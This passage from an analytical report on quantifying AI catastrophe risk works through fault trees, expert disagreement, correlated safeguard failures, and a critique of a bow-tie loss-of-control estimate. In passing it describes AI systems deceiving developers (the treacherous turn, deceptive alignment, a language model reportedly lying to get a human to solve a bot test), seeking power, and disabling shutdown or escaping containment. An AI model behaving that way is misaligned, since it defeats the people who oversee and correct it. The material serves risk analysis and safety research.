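OR: 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.9375, or 93.75 percent

Another "AND/OR?" gate joins the measures before launch to those during takeoff. If the measures during takeoff also fail with probability 0.5, the four combinations of gates give these probabilities of ending up with unsafe goals:

| | Any one of the four measures before launch is enough | All four measures before launch are necessary |
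|---|---|---|
| Success at either stage is enough | 3% | 47% |
| Success at both stages is necessary | 53% | 97% |

Barrett and Baum suggest that a modeller could calculate every combination and give each a probability. If the four combinations are equally probable, the average is 50 percent. Reporting only this average hides that settling the logic could move the estimate almost to 0 or 100 percent, even if nobody learned anything more about the individual measures.

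The correct gate may also be a combination of AND and OR. Barrett and Baum point out that safe goals may be useless unless they are also stable, but that an AI open to training may need neither at launch. If both are true, the attempt before launch fails only if safety or stability fails and both openness to training and the catch-all measure fail too. With the same inputs, the probability of failure is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1875. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* likewise treats pure AND and pure OR models as simplifications, since real disasters can combine both.

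The gap between AND and OR also depends on whether the measures fail independently. If all four always failed together, because one misunderstanding of how AIs form goals would defeat them all, both gates would give 50 percent. The analyst therefore has to ask what the measures have in common as well as how many of them safety requires.

### Locating the disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel

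Barrett and Baum used only Boolean (yes-or-no) variables. They declined to give probabilities because many were highly uncertain and rigorous estimates would have required much more research. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) later added illustrative numbers to the six main conditions to see how a disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel would affect the estimated risk.

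Researchers disagree about whether people could recognise an AI's bad values while it is still less intelligent than they are. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. Goertzel thinks that an AI would reveal its values before it learned to hide them, because sustaining lies is difficult. Baum and colleagues call this scenario the "sordid stumble" and connect the dispute to containment, since people could contain a dangerous AI more easily if they recognised it early.

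Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI human values. Bostrom thinks people could fail even with strong precautions, while Goertzel considers the task harder than teaching an AI most other concepts but not extraordinarily hard. Finally, they disagree about whether an AI would improve its own values. Bostrom expects it to protect its current goals, because a future version with different goals would not pursue them. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on universal values, though people might not like all the results.

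Baum and colleagues translated these positions into probabilities and gave each position a weight according to how plausible they found it:

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
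| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |

Neither Bostrom nor Goertzel supplied these numbers. Baum and colleagues set the other three conditions to 1 for convenience and multiplied, which gave a probability of catastrophe of 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about 0.25. Using only Bostrom's positions gave 0.51, using only Goertzel's gave 0.1, and weighting the two equally gave 0.26. The weights matter more than the closeness of 0.25 and 0.26 suggests, because Baum and colleagues favoured Goertzel on two conditions and Bostrom on the other, and the effects happened to cancel out.

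Changing one input at a time shows where the fivefold difference comes from. Goertzel's inputs give 0.1. Replacing only his containment figure with Bostrom's raises the result to 0.12. Replacing only the figure for the AI's own goals raises it to 0.19, and replacing only the one for human attempts raises it to 0.225. By this calculation, the difficulty of giving an AI human values matters most. But that ranking depends on the inputs. Baum and colleagues set the two containment figures only 0.1 apart because recognising an AI's values is just one part of containing it.

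Weighting the experts separately for each condition also assumes that whether an expert is right about one condition is independent of whether he is right about the others. If instead either Bostrom or Goertzel is right about everything, with equal probability, the average is (0.513 + 0.1) / 2, or about 0.31, rather than 0.26. Barrett and Baum warn in their companion chapter that merging expert judgments can hide differences in basic assumptions.

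Baum and colleagues say 0.25 is probably too high, potentially by several orders of magnitude, partly because they are far from certain that anyone will create a seed AI. They also accept that Bostrom and Goertzel could both be wrong, in which case the probability could be almost anything between 0 and 1. The study is therefore more useful for finding which disagreements matter than for estimating the risk.

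The original ASI-PATH diagram is missing an arrow from confinement to the AI's goals. It shows confinement affecting only the chance that an ASI escapes, but Baum and colleagues point out that strong confinement could also prevent an AI from learning human values through contact with people. Bostrom has favoured an isolated international project, while Goertzel argues that an open one would be safer. Suppose, for illustration, that confinement cuts the probability of containment failure from 0.6 to 0.4 but raises the probability of unsafe goals from 0.5 to 0.8. Their product rises from 0.30 to 0.32, so confinement makes catastrophe slightly more likely. An analyst using the original diagram would count the same policy as a clear improvement, because the diagram omits the effect on goals.

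### What has dated and what still works

One reason behind the 2017 weights no longer holds. Baum and colleagues gave the treacherous turn a weight of only 0.1, partly because the AIs of the time were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. By 2024, language models had shown some ability to deceive. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum 2024) describes one that reportedly claimed to have a vision impairment so that a human worker would solve an online test meant to block bots. People noticed this deception, so it does not refute Goertzel's view. But even raising the weight to 0.5 would increase the overall estimate only from 0.25 to 0.27, because Baum and colleagues had allowed only a small gap on containment.

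Whole brain emulation looks out of place as one of the two main routes to a seed AI. Baum's 2024 model leaves out all types of seed AI, including this one, and instead covers the capabilities an AI would need to take over, such as strategizing, hacking and manipulating people. Keeping the branch in ASI-PATH barely changes the total probability, because it is a very unlikely route under an OR gate. The larger problem is that ASI-PATH has no separate branch for large language models, where analysts now need detail, although coding agents resemble its "self-improvement specialist".

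Recursive self-improvement is still a concern, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes it among the feared pathways to disaster. But the picture of a single seed AI with a clear launch date is outdated. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents that can change a developer's code and infrastructure, and potentially the systems that train and evaluate them. People could lose control of this process gradually, without any dramatic failure. It would be hard to say when a seed AI had come into existence. If AI agents also helped with monitoring, it would also be hard to separate the seed AI's creation from the failure of containment.

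Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use fault trees for this problem. They argue that the method traces accidents to failures of individual parts and can miss dangers that arise from how working parts interact. A modeller could still add "human reviewers no longer catch dangerous changes" as a basic event, but would need another method to explain how it came about.

ASI-PATH also leaves out many routes to catastrophe. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, argues that an AI could kill ten million people or more without being able to dominate the world. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several weak AIs attack early to avoid being preempted by a stronger rival. In another, companies and governments voluntarily hand over control because AI is profitable. Unlike ASI-PATH, Barrett and Baum's companion tree allows for people building an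 ASI directly, without a seed AI. A modeller can keep ASI-PATH as one branch and add the omitted routes beside it under an OR gate.

The tree's top-level division has held up better than the branches below it. Baum's 2024 model still multiplies the probability that AI can take over by the probability that it then does so and causes a catastrophe. This works for a gradual takeover by many connected systems as well as a sudden one by a single AI. The five types of goal-safety failure also apply without a seed AI, since developers of a language model can choose a bad training target, make a coding error or let an intruder tamper with the result.

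## Putting racing, policy and security into the tree

A modeller who wants to add racing, regulation or security to a fault tree such as ASI-PATH has four ways to do it:

| Encoding | What the modeller does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Event under an AND gate | Adds the condition as one more input | The failure cannot happen without the condition |
| Switch | Builds a tree for each state of the condition and selects one | The condition adds or removes parts of the tree |
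| Multiplier | Scales the probabilities of the basic events | The evidence is about relative effects, such as "twice as many missed faults" |
| Parent node | Converts the tree to a Bayesian network and draws arrows from the condition | The condition is uncertain and affects several basic events |

### Security

Security is partly an event and partly a condition. Thieves can steal a model's weights only if they try and the defences fail, so "theft attempted" and "defences fail" belong under an AND gate. If their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.25, the probability of theft is 0.1. These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

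The strength of the defences is a condition, but it changes only one basic event, so a multiplier is enough to represent it. If better access controls halve the 0.25, the probability of theft falls to 0.05.

A theft can also defeat several safeguards at once, because the thieves run a copy that the developer cannot monitor or shut down. Some extended fault trees can represent this with a functional dependency gate, which Portinale describes in *Bayesian Belief Networks in Reliability*. In this gate, one trigger event forces a set of other events to occur. Theft could be the trigger, and the dependent events would be the failures of each of the developer's safeguards. Racing could not be the trigger, because safeguards sometimes work during a race.

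### Regulation

A licensing law can add a step to the tree, because a regulator must then review each system before its release, and that review can fail. The modeller can draw the trees with and without the law and add a switch, which fault-tree analysts call a house event, to select the one that applies.

Suppose that without the law, as in the first fault tree, the probability of deployment is 0.3 and the probability that safeguards fail is 0.4, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.12. If the review misses half of all dangerous systems, the probability of catastrophe with the law is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06. A government deciding whether to pass the law would compare these two results. A developer who doesn't know whether the law will pass has to take a weighted average of them. If the law has a 40 percent chance of passing, that average is 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.096.

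The developer could get the same answer from a single tree. The review lets a dangerous system through with probability 0.5 if the law passes and 1 if it does not, which averages 0.8. Multiplying 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 also gives 0.096. This shortcut works because the law affects only one basic event.

Now suppose the law also requires better safeguards, which fail with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4. The probability of catastrophe with the law is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03, and the correct average is 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.084. Averaging each event separately gives 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.077, which is too low because the developer who escapes the review also has the worse safeguards.

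### Racing

Racing affects many basic events at once, so the shortcut fails for it too. The modeller could get the right answer by building two trees with the same shape but different probabilities, solving each completely, and then averaging the results. But three levels of racing and two possible laws would require six trees. A parent node is more convenient, but it treats racing as chance, whereas developers and states choose their pace partly in response to incentives.

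Multipliers are a good way to fill in the tables of such a network when experts find it easier to compare a hurried developer with a typical one than to give absolute probabilities. If the typical failure rate is an average over times with and without a race, the multipliers, weighted by probability, must average 1. For example, if a race has a probability of 0.1 and multiplies the failure rate by 8.2, the multiplier without a race must be 0.2, because 0.1 × 8.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1. A modeller who applies the 8.2 but leaves the rate without a race at the typical value inadvertently raises the overall failure rate by 72 percent.

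Large multipliers can also produce impossible probabilities. For example, tripling 0.4 gives 1.2. Multiplying the odds instead avoids this. A probability of 0.4 means odds of 2 to 3, and tripling them gives 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67.

### Why average failure rates are not enough

Suppose a developer has three safeguards, any one of which can prevent a catastrophe, and each fails 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

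Suppose instead that racing, with a probability of 0.1, raises each failure rate to 82 percent and that its absence lowers each rate to 2 percent. The average rate is still 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.1. If the safeguards are independent once we know whether there is a race, then:

P(all three fail) = 0.1 × 0.82³ + 0.9 × 0.02³ = 0.055

This is 5.5 percent, about 55 times the earlier figure, even though no safeguard has become less reliable on average.

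In general, write r for the state of the shared condition and pᵢ(r) for the failure rate of safeguard i in that state. The correct formula multiplies within each state and then averages:

P(all n fail) = Σ P(r) × p₁(r) × p₂(r) × … × pₙ(r), summed over all states r

Multiplying the average rates reverses these steps. With two safeguards, it is easy to find the size of the error. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average rates, and expand the product of the deviations from them:

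(p₁ − a₁)(p₂ − a₂) = p₁p₂ − a₁p₂ − a₂p₁ + a₁a₂

Averaging both sides over r turns the right-hand side into the average of p₁p₂ minus a₁a₂. The left-hand side becomes the covariance of the two failure rates, so:

P(both fail) = a₁a₂ + covariance of p₁ and p₂

The covariance between the failures of two safeguards in the example is 0.1 × 0.72² + 0.9 × 0.08² = 0.0576. The probability that both fail is therefore 0.01 + 0.0576 = 0.0676, compared with 0.01 if they failed independently.

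When the safeguards have identical failure rates, the covariance is a variance and can't be negative. Multiplying the averages then underestimates the risk whenever the rate varies, and the same is true of three or more identical safeguards. With two safeguards, if the condition raises one failure rate and lowers the other, multiplying the averages overestimates the risk. In ASI-PATH, for example, an early launch might make containment easier and safe goals harder to achieve. Suppose early and late launches are equally likely. Containment fails with probability 0.4 after an early launch and 0.6 after a late one, and the goals are unsafe with probability 0.8 after an early launch and 0.4 after a late one. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, but the correct probability is 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28.

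The gate matters as well. Suppose now that the developer needs all three safeguards, so that a catastrophe follows if at least one fails. With independent failures, the OR formula gives 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. With racing as a shared condition:

P(at least one fails) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.18³) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.98³) = 0.152

Racing therefore reduces the risk from 27.1 to 15.2 percent under an OR gate, compared with independent safeguards that have the same average rates. Counting the failures in 1,000 possible futures shows why:

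| Number of safeguards that fail | Futures if failures are independent | Futures if racing is a shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 848 |
| One | 243 | 60 |
| Two | 27 | 37 |
| All three | 1 | 55 |

Both columns contain about 300 failures. The shared condition concentrates them in fewer futures, so more futures have no failures and more have three.

Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal whether their failures are independent or linked by racing, because the long-run failure rate is 10 percent in both cases. The difference shows in how often safeguards fail together. When one fails, the probability of a race rises from 0.1 to 0.82, and the probability that a second safeguard also fails is 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.68. If failures were independent, the probability of a second failure would still be 0.1.

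The shared condition also makes extra safeguards less useful. A fourth one with the same failure rates would cut the probability of total failure only from 5.5 to 4.5 percent, whereas a fourth independent safeguard would cut it tenfold. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, compares such conditions to an earthquake, which shakes every part of a building at once, and advises making redundant parts fail as independently as possible. For AI safeguards, this might mean having different teams build them, including one outside the company that is in a hurry.

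Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events, and a recent bow-tie model of loss of control treats its barriers as independent. Jackson and colleagues point out the same weakness in some cybersecurity models based on Factor Analysis of Information Risk.

### The beta factor

Engineers often know that redundant parts tend to fail together but cannot list all the reasons. The beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s, represents this tendency with a single number. Let Q be the probability that one component fails, and let β be the fraction of its failures that come from causes disabling every component in the group. Each component then fails by itself with probability (1 − β)Q, and all of them fail together with probability βQ. For n components:

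P(all n fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

In a fault tree, the analyst adds a basic event such as "a common cause disables every safeguard" and uses an OR gate to combine it with the AND gate for separate failures. If each of three safeguards fails with probability Q = 0.1, and a fraction β = 0.1 of that probability comes from the common cause, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107, more than ten times the 0.001 for independent failures.

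A β of 0.55 reproduces the 5.5 percent from the racing example. It doesn't work for other numbers of safeguards, though:

| Number of safeguards | All fail, with racing as a shared condition | All fail, with β = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| Three | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Four | 4.5% | 5.5% |

In the beta-factor model, the common cause always disables every safeguard, so adding a fourth seems almost worthless. In the racing example, each safeguard still has an 18 percent chance of working during a race. The beta factor therefore suits the theft of model weights better than it suits racing.

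Nuclear analysts now mostly use more detailed versions, the alpha-factor and Multiple Greek Letter models, which give separate probabilities to causes that disable two components, three components and so on. They estimate these probabilities from plant operating records. Nobody has comparable records for AI safeguards, so a modeller has to choose β by judgment. β also doesn't identify the cause, so a modeller can't use it to estimate how much a treaty against racing would help.

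### From management to component failures

The System-Action-Management model, or SAM, does identify the causes. Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, developed it because risk analysts usually concentrated on the physical system and did not explain why people made the mistakes that damaged it. The analyst begins with a risk model of the system, adds the decisions and actions that affect its components, and then adds the management factors that influence those actions, such as training, incentives and the selection of staff. In its simplest form, with m for a management policy and a for what the staff do:

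P(failure | m) = Σ P(a | m) × P(failure | a), summed over all actions a

The last factor comes from the fault tree, with each component's probability adjusted for the action. Careless maintenance can raise several of these probabilities at once, so it is a shared condition, like racing.

Murphy and Paté-Cornell offer three ways to estimate how management influences what people intend to do: a rational model, a bounded-rationality model and a rule-based model. A separate calculation covers whether people carry out those intentions correctly. The choice of model could matter for an AI developer. If engineers skip safety tests because their bonuses depend on the release date, the rational model would predict that changing the bonuses helps. If they skip the tests because they are following a checklist, the manager needs to change the checklist.

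The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* applies SAM to an oil tanker that loses propulsion, drifts and runs aground. The quality of maintenance affects the chance of losing propulsion, while the crew's skill affects both the drifting and the grounding. The company's budgets and personnel management influence both maintenance and skill. The example is part of a critique of a study of tanker traffic in Prince William Sound, Alaska. That study assumed that human error causes 80 percent of the risk and technical failure 20 percent. Such a split is arbitrary, because analysts can trace almost any technical failure back to someone's decision. It can also count a maintenance error twice, once as human error and again as the breakdown it causes. A modeller who asked experts what share of AI risk comes from racing would run into both problems.

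### An application to anaesthesia

Paté-Cornell, Murphy and colleagues (1996), in *Patient risk in anesthesia*, used this approach to find out which hospital policies would save the most patients. They considered healthy patients in modern hospitals and defined an accident as death or severe brain damage. An accident begins with one of seven initiating events, such as a breathing tube coming loose, and happens if the anaesthetist does not correct the problem in time. The formula sums over initiating events i and states of the anaesthetist j:

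P(accident | policy) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(state j | policy) × P(event i | state j) × P(accident | event i, state j)

The anaesthetist's state appears in all three factors because it can affect the chance of an initiating event and the speed of the response. For each state, experts estimated multipliers for the probabilities of the initiating events and for the time needed to notice and correct them. Paté-Cornell and colleagues scaled the multipliers so that the averages matched the overall rates.

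They estimated about 71 accidents per million operations. The table gives five of the ten states, and the last column follows from the two before it:

| State of the anaesthetist | Share of operations | Accidents per million operations | Share of all accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | 53% | 7 | 5% |
| Fatigue | 10% | 86 | 12% |
| Drug abuse | 3% | 104 | 4% |
| Lack of training | 12% | 134 | 23% |
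| Trainee without enough supervision | 4% | 490 | 28% |

A policy changes the second column. The experts thought strict supervision rules would halve the share of operations by unsupervised trainees, from 4 to 2 percent. If the newly supervised trainees perform like anaesthetists with no problem, the rules prevent 0.02 × (490 − 7), or about 10, accidents per million operations, a reduction of 14 percent. Retesting all anaesthetists every three years would reduce accidents by 29 percent, and annual simulator training would reduce them by 16 percent.

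Paté-Cornell and colleagues had expected substance abuse to be a primary concern, but random drug tests reduced the risk by only 1 percent. Serious abuse was rare, and it affected performance less than they had supposed. The result also depends on who replaces the doctors the tests remove. Paté-Cornell and colleagues assumed the replacements would have the usual mix of problems. If the replacements had no problems, the same inputs would give a reduction of about 4 percent. An AI modeller has to make a similar assumption when a law shuts down the most careless developer, because somebody else may build the same system with ordinary care or with none.

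Many of the inputs were expert judgments. The main experts thought an unsupervised trainee was ten times as likely as the average anaesthetist to put the breathing tube into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe, but other experts doubted that the figure was so high. Paté-Cornell and colleagues were therefore less confident about the benefit of supervision than about that of retesting, which reduced several problems. They could at least compare the overall accident rate with hospital statistics. AI catastrophe has no such rate, so an AI version of the model could more plausibly rank policies than predict how many disasters they would prevent.

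The formula also assumes that policies affect patients only through the anaesthetist's state. It leaves out, for example, a policy that makes anaesthetists with no problem of their own feel less pressured to work too fast. In an AI model, the same assumption would mean that an international agreement could reduce risk only by reducing racing, even if it also created a shared team of inspectors.

### Converting the tree into a network

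A modeller who already has a fault tree can keep it and add conditions such as racing behind it, using the conversion that Andrea Bobbio and colleagues described in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping Fault Trees* (2001). Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, give the steps:

1. Create one node for each basic event, with the event's probability, even if the event appears in several places in the tree.
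2. Create one node for the output of each gate.
3. Draw an arrow from each input of a gate to its output.
4. Give each output the table of zeros and ones that matches its gate.

Using one node per event prevents the common mistake of treating a single event as several independent ones. The earlier fault tree with monitoring and shutdown could also be drawn as an OR gate above its two minimal cut sets, both of which contain "dangerous system deployed". If the modeller gives each cut set its own deployment node, the probability of the top event comes out as 1 − (1 − 0.075) × (1 − 0.06) = 0.13 instead of the correct 0.12.

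At this point the network gives the same answers as the tree. To add racing to the example with three safeguards, the modeller creates a racing node, draws an arrow from it to each safeguard's failure, and replaces each 10 percent failure probability with two, 82 percent with racing and 2 percent without. The modeller now has to estimate seven probabilities instead of three. The gates and minimal cut sets stay the same, but the modeller can no longer find a cut set's probability by multiplying average rates.

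Portinale and Bobbio demonstrate this kind of addition on an industrial controller with three processors and two power supplies. A faulty power supply can send too high a voltage and damage the processors. The fault tree could not represent this, but the network does, with arrows from each supply to all three processors. One supply with an over-voltage damages a given processor with probability 2/3, and two do so with probability 1 − (1/3)² = 0.89.

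That calculation is a form of "noisy-OR", which assumes that each cause has its own independent chance of producing the effect. Suppose racing defeats monitoring with probability 0.5 and a shortage of trained staff does so with probability 0.2. The modeller can also account for unlisted causes by adding a "leak", the probability that monitoring fails when neither listed cause is present. If the leak is 0.1, monitoring fails with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64 when both causes are present. With five possible causes, noisy-OR requires only six numbers, while a full table has 32 rows. But noisy-OR is only suitable if the causes act separately. If trained staff can compensate for a rushed schedule, but a rushed team without enough of them almost always fails, the modeller needs the full table.

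The gates can also be uncertain. Portinale describes a gate for two components with a number c, the probability that the system survives when exactly one of them fails. It is an AND gate if c is 1 and an OR gate if c is 0. This would suit the gates that Barrett and Baum labelled "AND/OR?" in ASI-PATH. If each component fails independently with probability 0.5, the system fails with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × (1 − c), which ranges from 25 percent when c is 1 to 75 percent when c is 0. Portinale and Bobbio point out that minimal cut sets no longer make sense with such gates, because a combination of events may or may not cause the top event. The modeller can instead look for the combinations that are most probable given that the top event has occurred.

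Whether such a network can predict a policy's effect depends on what its arrows mean. The National Academies appendix notes that the arrows in an influence diagram show which probabilities the analyst has made conditional on which variables, and need not run from cause to effect. Suppose reckless managers both join races and neglect safeguards. Records of past failures could then show the 82 and 2 percent from the example even if racing did no damage. The network would still forecast failures correctly, but a treaty that ended the race would leave the same managers in charge and the safeguards as weak as before. To predict the treaty's effect, the modeller has to add the managers as a parent of both racing and the safeguards, then estimate the effect of racing when the managers stay the same.

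## Testing a bow-tie model that puts loss of control at 12.8 percent

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI*, a bow-tie study released as a preprint in June 2026, puts the probability that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent. The study relies heavily on the assumption that barriers fail independently.

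The researchers published every input with a note on its source and stated their main assumptions, so anyone can redo the calculation. The totals in this section were recalculated from those inputs unless they are attributed to the study. The racing figures also depend on assumed multipliers.

### Six paths to loss of control

The top event is "loss of human control over advanced AI with autonomous strategic agency". This has no threshold that Howard's clairvoyant could check. To its left are six threats, each with a base probability and two or three preventive barriers. The numbers in brackets are the barriers' probabilities of failure on demand:

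| Threat | Base probability | Preventive barriers | Path probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | Containment (0.6), compute and model scaling controls (0.4), scalable alignment (0.45) | 1.62% |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | Red-team tests and audits (0.5), international governance (0.55), compute and model scaling controls (0.4) | 1.98% |
| Deceptive alignment | 0.20 | Corrigibility training (0.6), interpretability and monitoring (0.5), scalable alignment (0.45) | 2.70% |
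| Value lock-in | 0.12 | Value updates and oversight (0.55), interpretability and monitoring (0.5), scalable alignment (0.45) | 1.49% |
| Subverted shutdown | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe (0.65), redundant kill switches (0.6), compute and model scaling controls (0.4) | 2.18% |
| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | Access control and licensing (0.45), international governance (0.55) | 2.48% |

Deceptive alignment means that an AI pretends to share its developers' goals. Corrigibility training is meant to make an AI accept correction, and scalable alignment techniques are meant to keep working as AI becomes more capable than its supervisors.

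The researchers multiply the probabilities along each path and add the products. For deceptive alignment, the product is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent. The six products add up to 12.4 percent.

The published median is slightly higher because the researchers gave each input a range instead of a single value. They used triangular distributions, in which the probability rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest. In each of 1,000 runs, a computer drew a random value for every input and calculated the total. For four of the six threats, the range extends further above the most likely value than below it, so the average draw is higher than the most likely value. Calculating the total from the average values gives 12.9 percent, close to the published figure.

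Two of the paths don't fit the diagram well. One is the misuse path, in which people weaponise an *aligned* AI. This need not involve any loss of control. The path accounts for a fifth of the total, partly because it has only two barriers. Without it, the total falls to 10.0 percent.

Subverted shutdown is the failure of a barrier. An AI that disables its off switch presumably does so in pursuit of something else, such as power. Because the researchers made subverted shutdown a separate threat, kill switches appear only on that path, and in the model they do nothing to stop a power-seeking or deceptive AI.

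Adding the paths' probabilities is correct only if no two paths can lead to loss of control together, and the researchers treat the threats as mutually exclusive. But a single AI system could deceive its developers, gather resources and disable its off switch. The upper bounds of the six base probabilities also add to 1.28, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events. The mistake has little effect at the base values, where the OR formula for independent paths gives 11.8 percent instead of 12.4.

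### Where the inputs came from

Nobody has measured how often international governance fails to stop a power-seeking AI, so the researchers inferred their numbers from surveys, books and reports. For 11 of the 17 preventive barriers, they acknowledge in their notes that they had no direct quote for the figure or range.

Some of these inferences change what the original number meant. To support the 0.45 for scalable alignment, the notes cite a 40 percent estimate from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith was estimating the chance that safe versions of powerful AI systems will be much harder to build than dangerous versions that still look attractive to deploy. That judgment concerns the difficulty of the problem and doesn't measure how often any particular technique fails.

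The notes also wrongly attribute to Carlsmith a figure of about 65 percent for AI systems resisting shutdown. In Carlsmith's argument, 65 percent is the probability that it becomes feasible to build powerful, strategically aware AI agents by 2070. It is also the probability that, if the earlier premises hold, some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage.

Other figures are hard to trace. The notes attribute several percentages to Harris, Harris and Beall's *Defense in Depth* (2024), an action plan that Gladstone AI prepared for review by the US State Department. One is that red-team testing, in which people attack a system to find its faults, fails against advanced deception 40 to 60 percent of the time. The study cites the plan's executive summary, which contains none of these percentages.

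In some places, the researchers appear to have entered a barrier's success rate as its failure probability. They write in their notes that access controls prevent about 45 percent of proliferation, which would make the failure probability about 0.55, but the table lists it as 0.45. Correcting this raises the total only from 12.4 to 13.0 percent, but the same confusion affects several barriers on the right of the bow-tie.

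The notes derive the base probability of power-seeking, 0.18, from a survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate in that survey for the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent, and the notes don't explain how 5 percent becomes 18. The respondents were estimating a final outcome, so they had presumably already allowed for the chance that safeguards work. Turning their answer into a base probability and then multiplying it by the probabilities that barriers fail risks counting the safeguards twice.

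### Why the interval is so narrow

The published interval is only 3.1 percentage points wide, mostly because the researchers drew the inputs independently. They take the narrow interval as a sign of consistency and robustness, although they describe the inputs as highly uncertain.

The left side of the model has 23 inputs, six for threats and 17 for barriers. Because the inputs are drawn independently, high and low draws largely cancel out in a typical run. The total would be 4.3 percent if every input were at its low bound and 30.1 percent if every input were at its high bound, but runs almost never come near either extreme. By a rough calculation, independent draws should give a 90 percent interval of about 11 to 15 percent, slightly wider than the published one.

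The cancellation isn't justified, because many of the errors in the inputs depend on the same unknowns. For example, if AI systems turn out to be better at deception than the researchers expect, deceptive alignment is more likely, and red-team tests, monitoring and corrigibility training are all less reliable.

If all 23 inputs are instead perfectly correlated, so that a run with one input at its fifth percentile has every other input there too, the 90 percent interval is 6.4 to 23.5 percent, more than five times as wide as the published one. Perfect correlation is no more realistic than independence, but the comparison shows how much the narrowness of the published interval depends on drawing the inputs independently.

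Some of the inputs are plainly the same quantity. The 17 barriers are only 11 different measures, because four of them recur:

- compute and model scaling controls, on three paths;
- scalable alignment, on three paths;
- interpretability and monitoring, on two paths;
- international governance, on two paths.

The simulation draws a new failure probability each time a measure appears in the model. In a single run, governance might fail with probability 0.47 against power-seeking and 0.63 against misuse. A measure could work better against one threat than another, but the researchers gave each measure the same range wherever it appears. Drawing one value per measure in each run would widen the interval by about a fifth without changing the average.

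More simulation runs would not solve the problem, because they reduce only random noise. Carlsmith reports a similar effect in his estimate. Low and high inputs gave results from about 1 to 40 percent, and sampling from distributions narrowed this range but missed some of the correlations. Experts also disagree much more than the bow-tie's interval suggests. When *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked about extinction or severe disempowerment caused by an inability to control AI, the middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points.

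### When the barriers fail together

Correlated draws mainly widen the interval, but the estimate itself can rise if barriers tend to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven alignment techniques for conditions that could defeat several at once. They concluded that deceptive alignment, if it emerged early in training, could undermine at least four of the seven, including the standard method of training an AI on human feedback. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, rests more on argument than experiment, but it casts doubt on the bow-tie's deceptive alignment path. All three barriers on that path are ways of training or inspecting an AI, and an AI that is good at pretending could fool all of them. The bow-tie model nevertheless uses the same value of 0.45 for scalable alignment on this path as on the other two.

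If the barriers on a path are fully dependent instead of independent, they all fail whenever the most reliable one does. The deceptive alignment path would then have a probability of 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 instead of 0.027, which would raise the total to 18.7 percent. If this happened on every path, the total would be 37.7 percent, about three times the original figure, with every threat and barrier still at its base value.

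The researchers warn that correlated failures could make their estimate too low, and they recommend stress tests and scenario planning. But the model has no mechanism that makes barriers fail together, so it can't show how large the effect might be.

Racing could be one such cause. Harris and colleagues call competition among the leading AI developers a key driver of the risks, and the study's notes on kill switches and governance mention races, yet the bow-tie has no node for racing. More elaborate bow-ties can include it as an "escalation factor", which Koessler and Schuett describe as a condition that makes barriers fail or work less well. However, they warn that the method does not account for interactions between causes and controls, and so does not suit competitive dynamics.

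To see what racing could do, suppose it has a probability of 0.5. It multiplies every preventive barrier's failure probability by 1.4, and its absence multiplies them by 0.6. These illustrative multipliers average 1, so no barrier becomes less reliable overall. At base values, the five paths with three barriers add up to 0.0997 and the misuse path, with two, contributes 0.0248. On the study's own summing rule:

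With racing: 0.0997 × 1.4³ + 0.0248 × 1.4² = 0.32

Without racing: 0.0997 × 0.6³ + 0.0248 × 0.6² = 0.03

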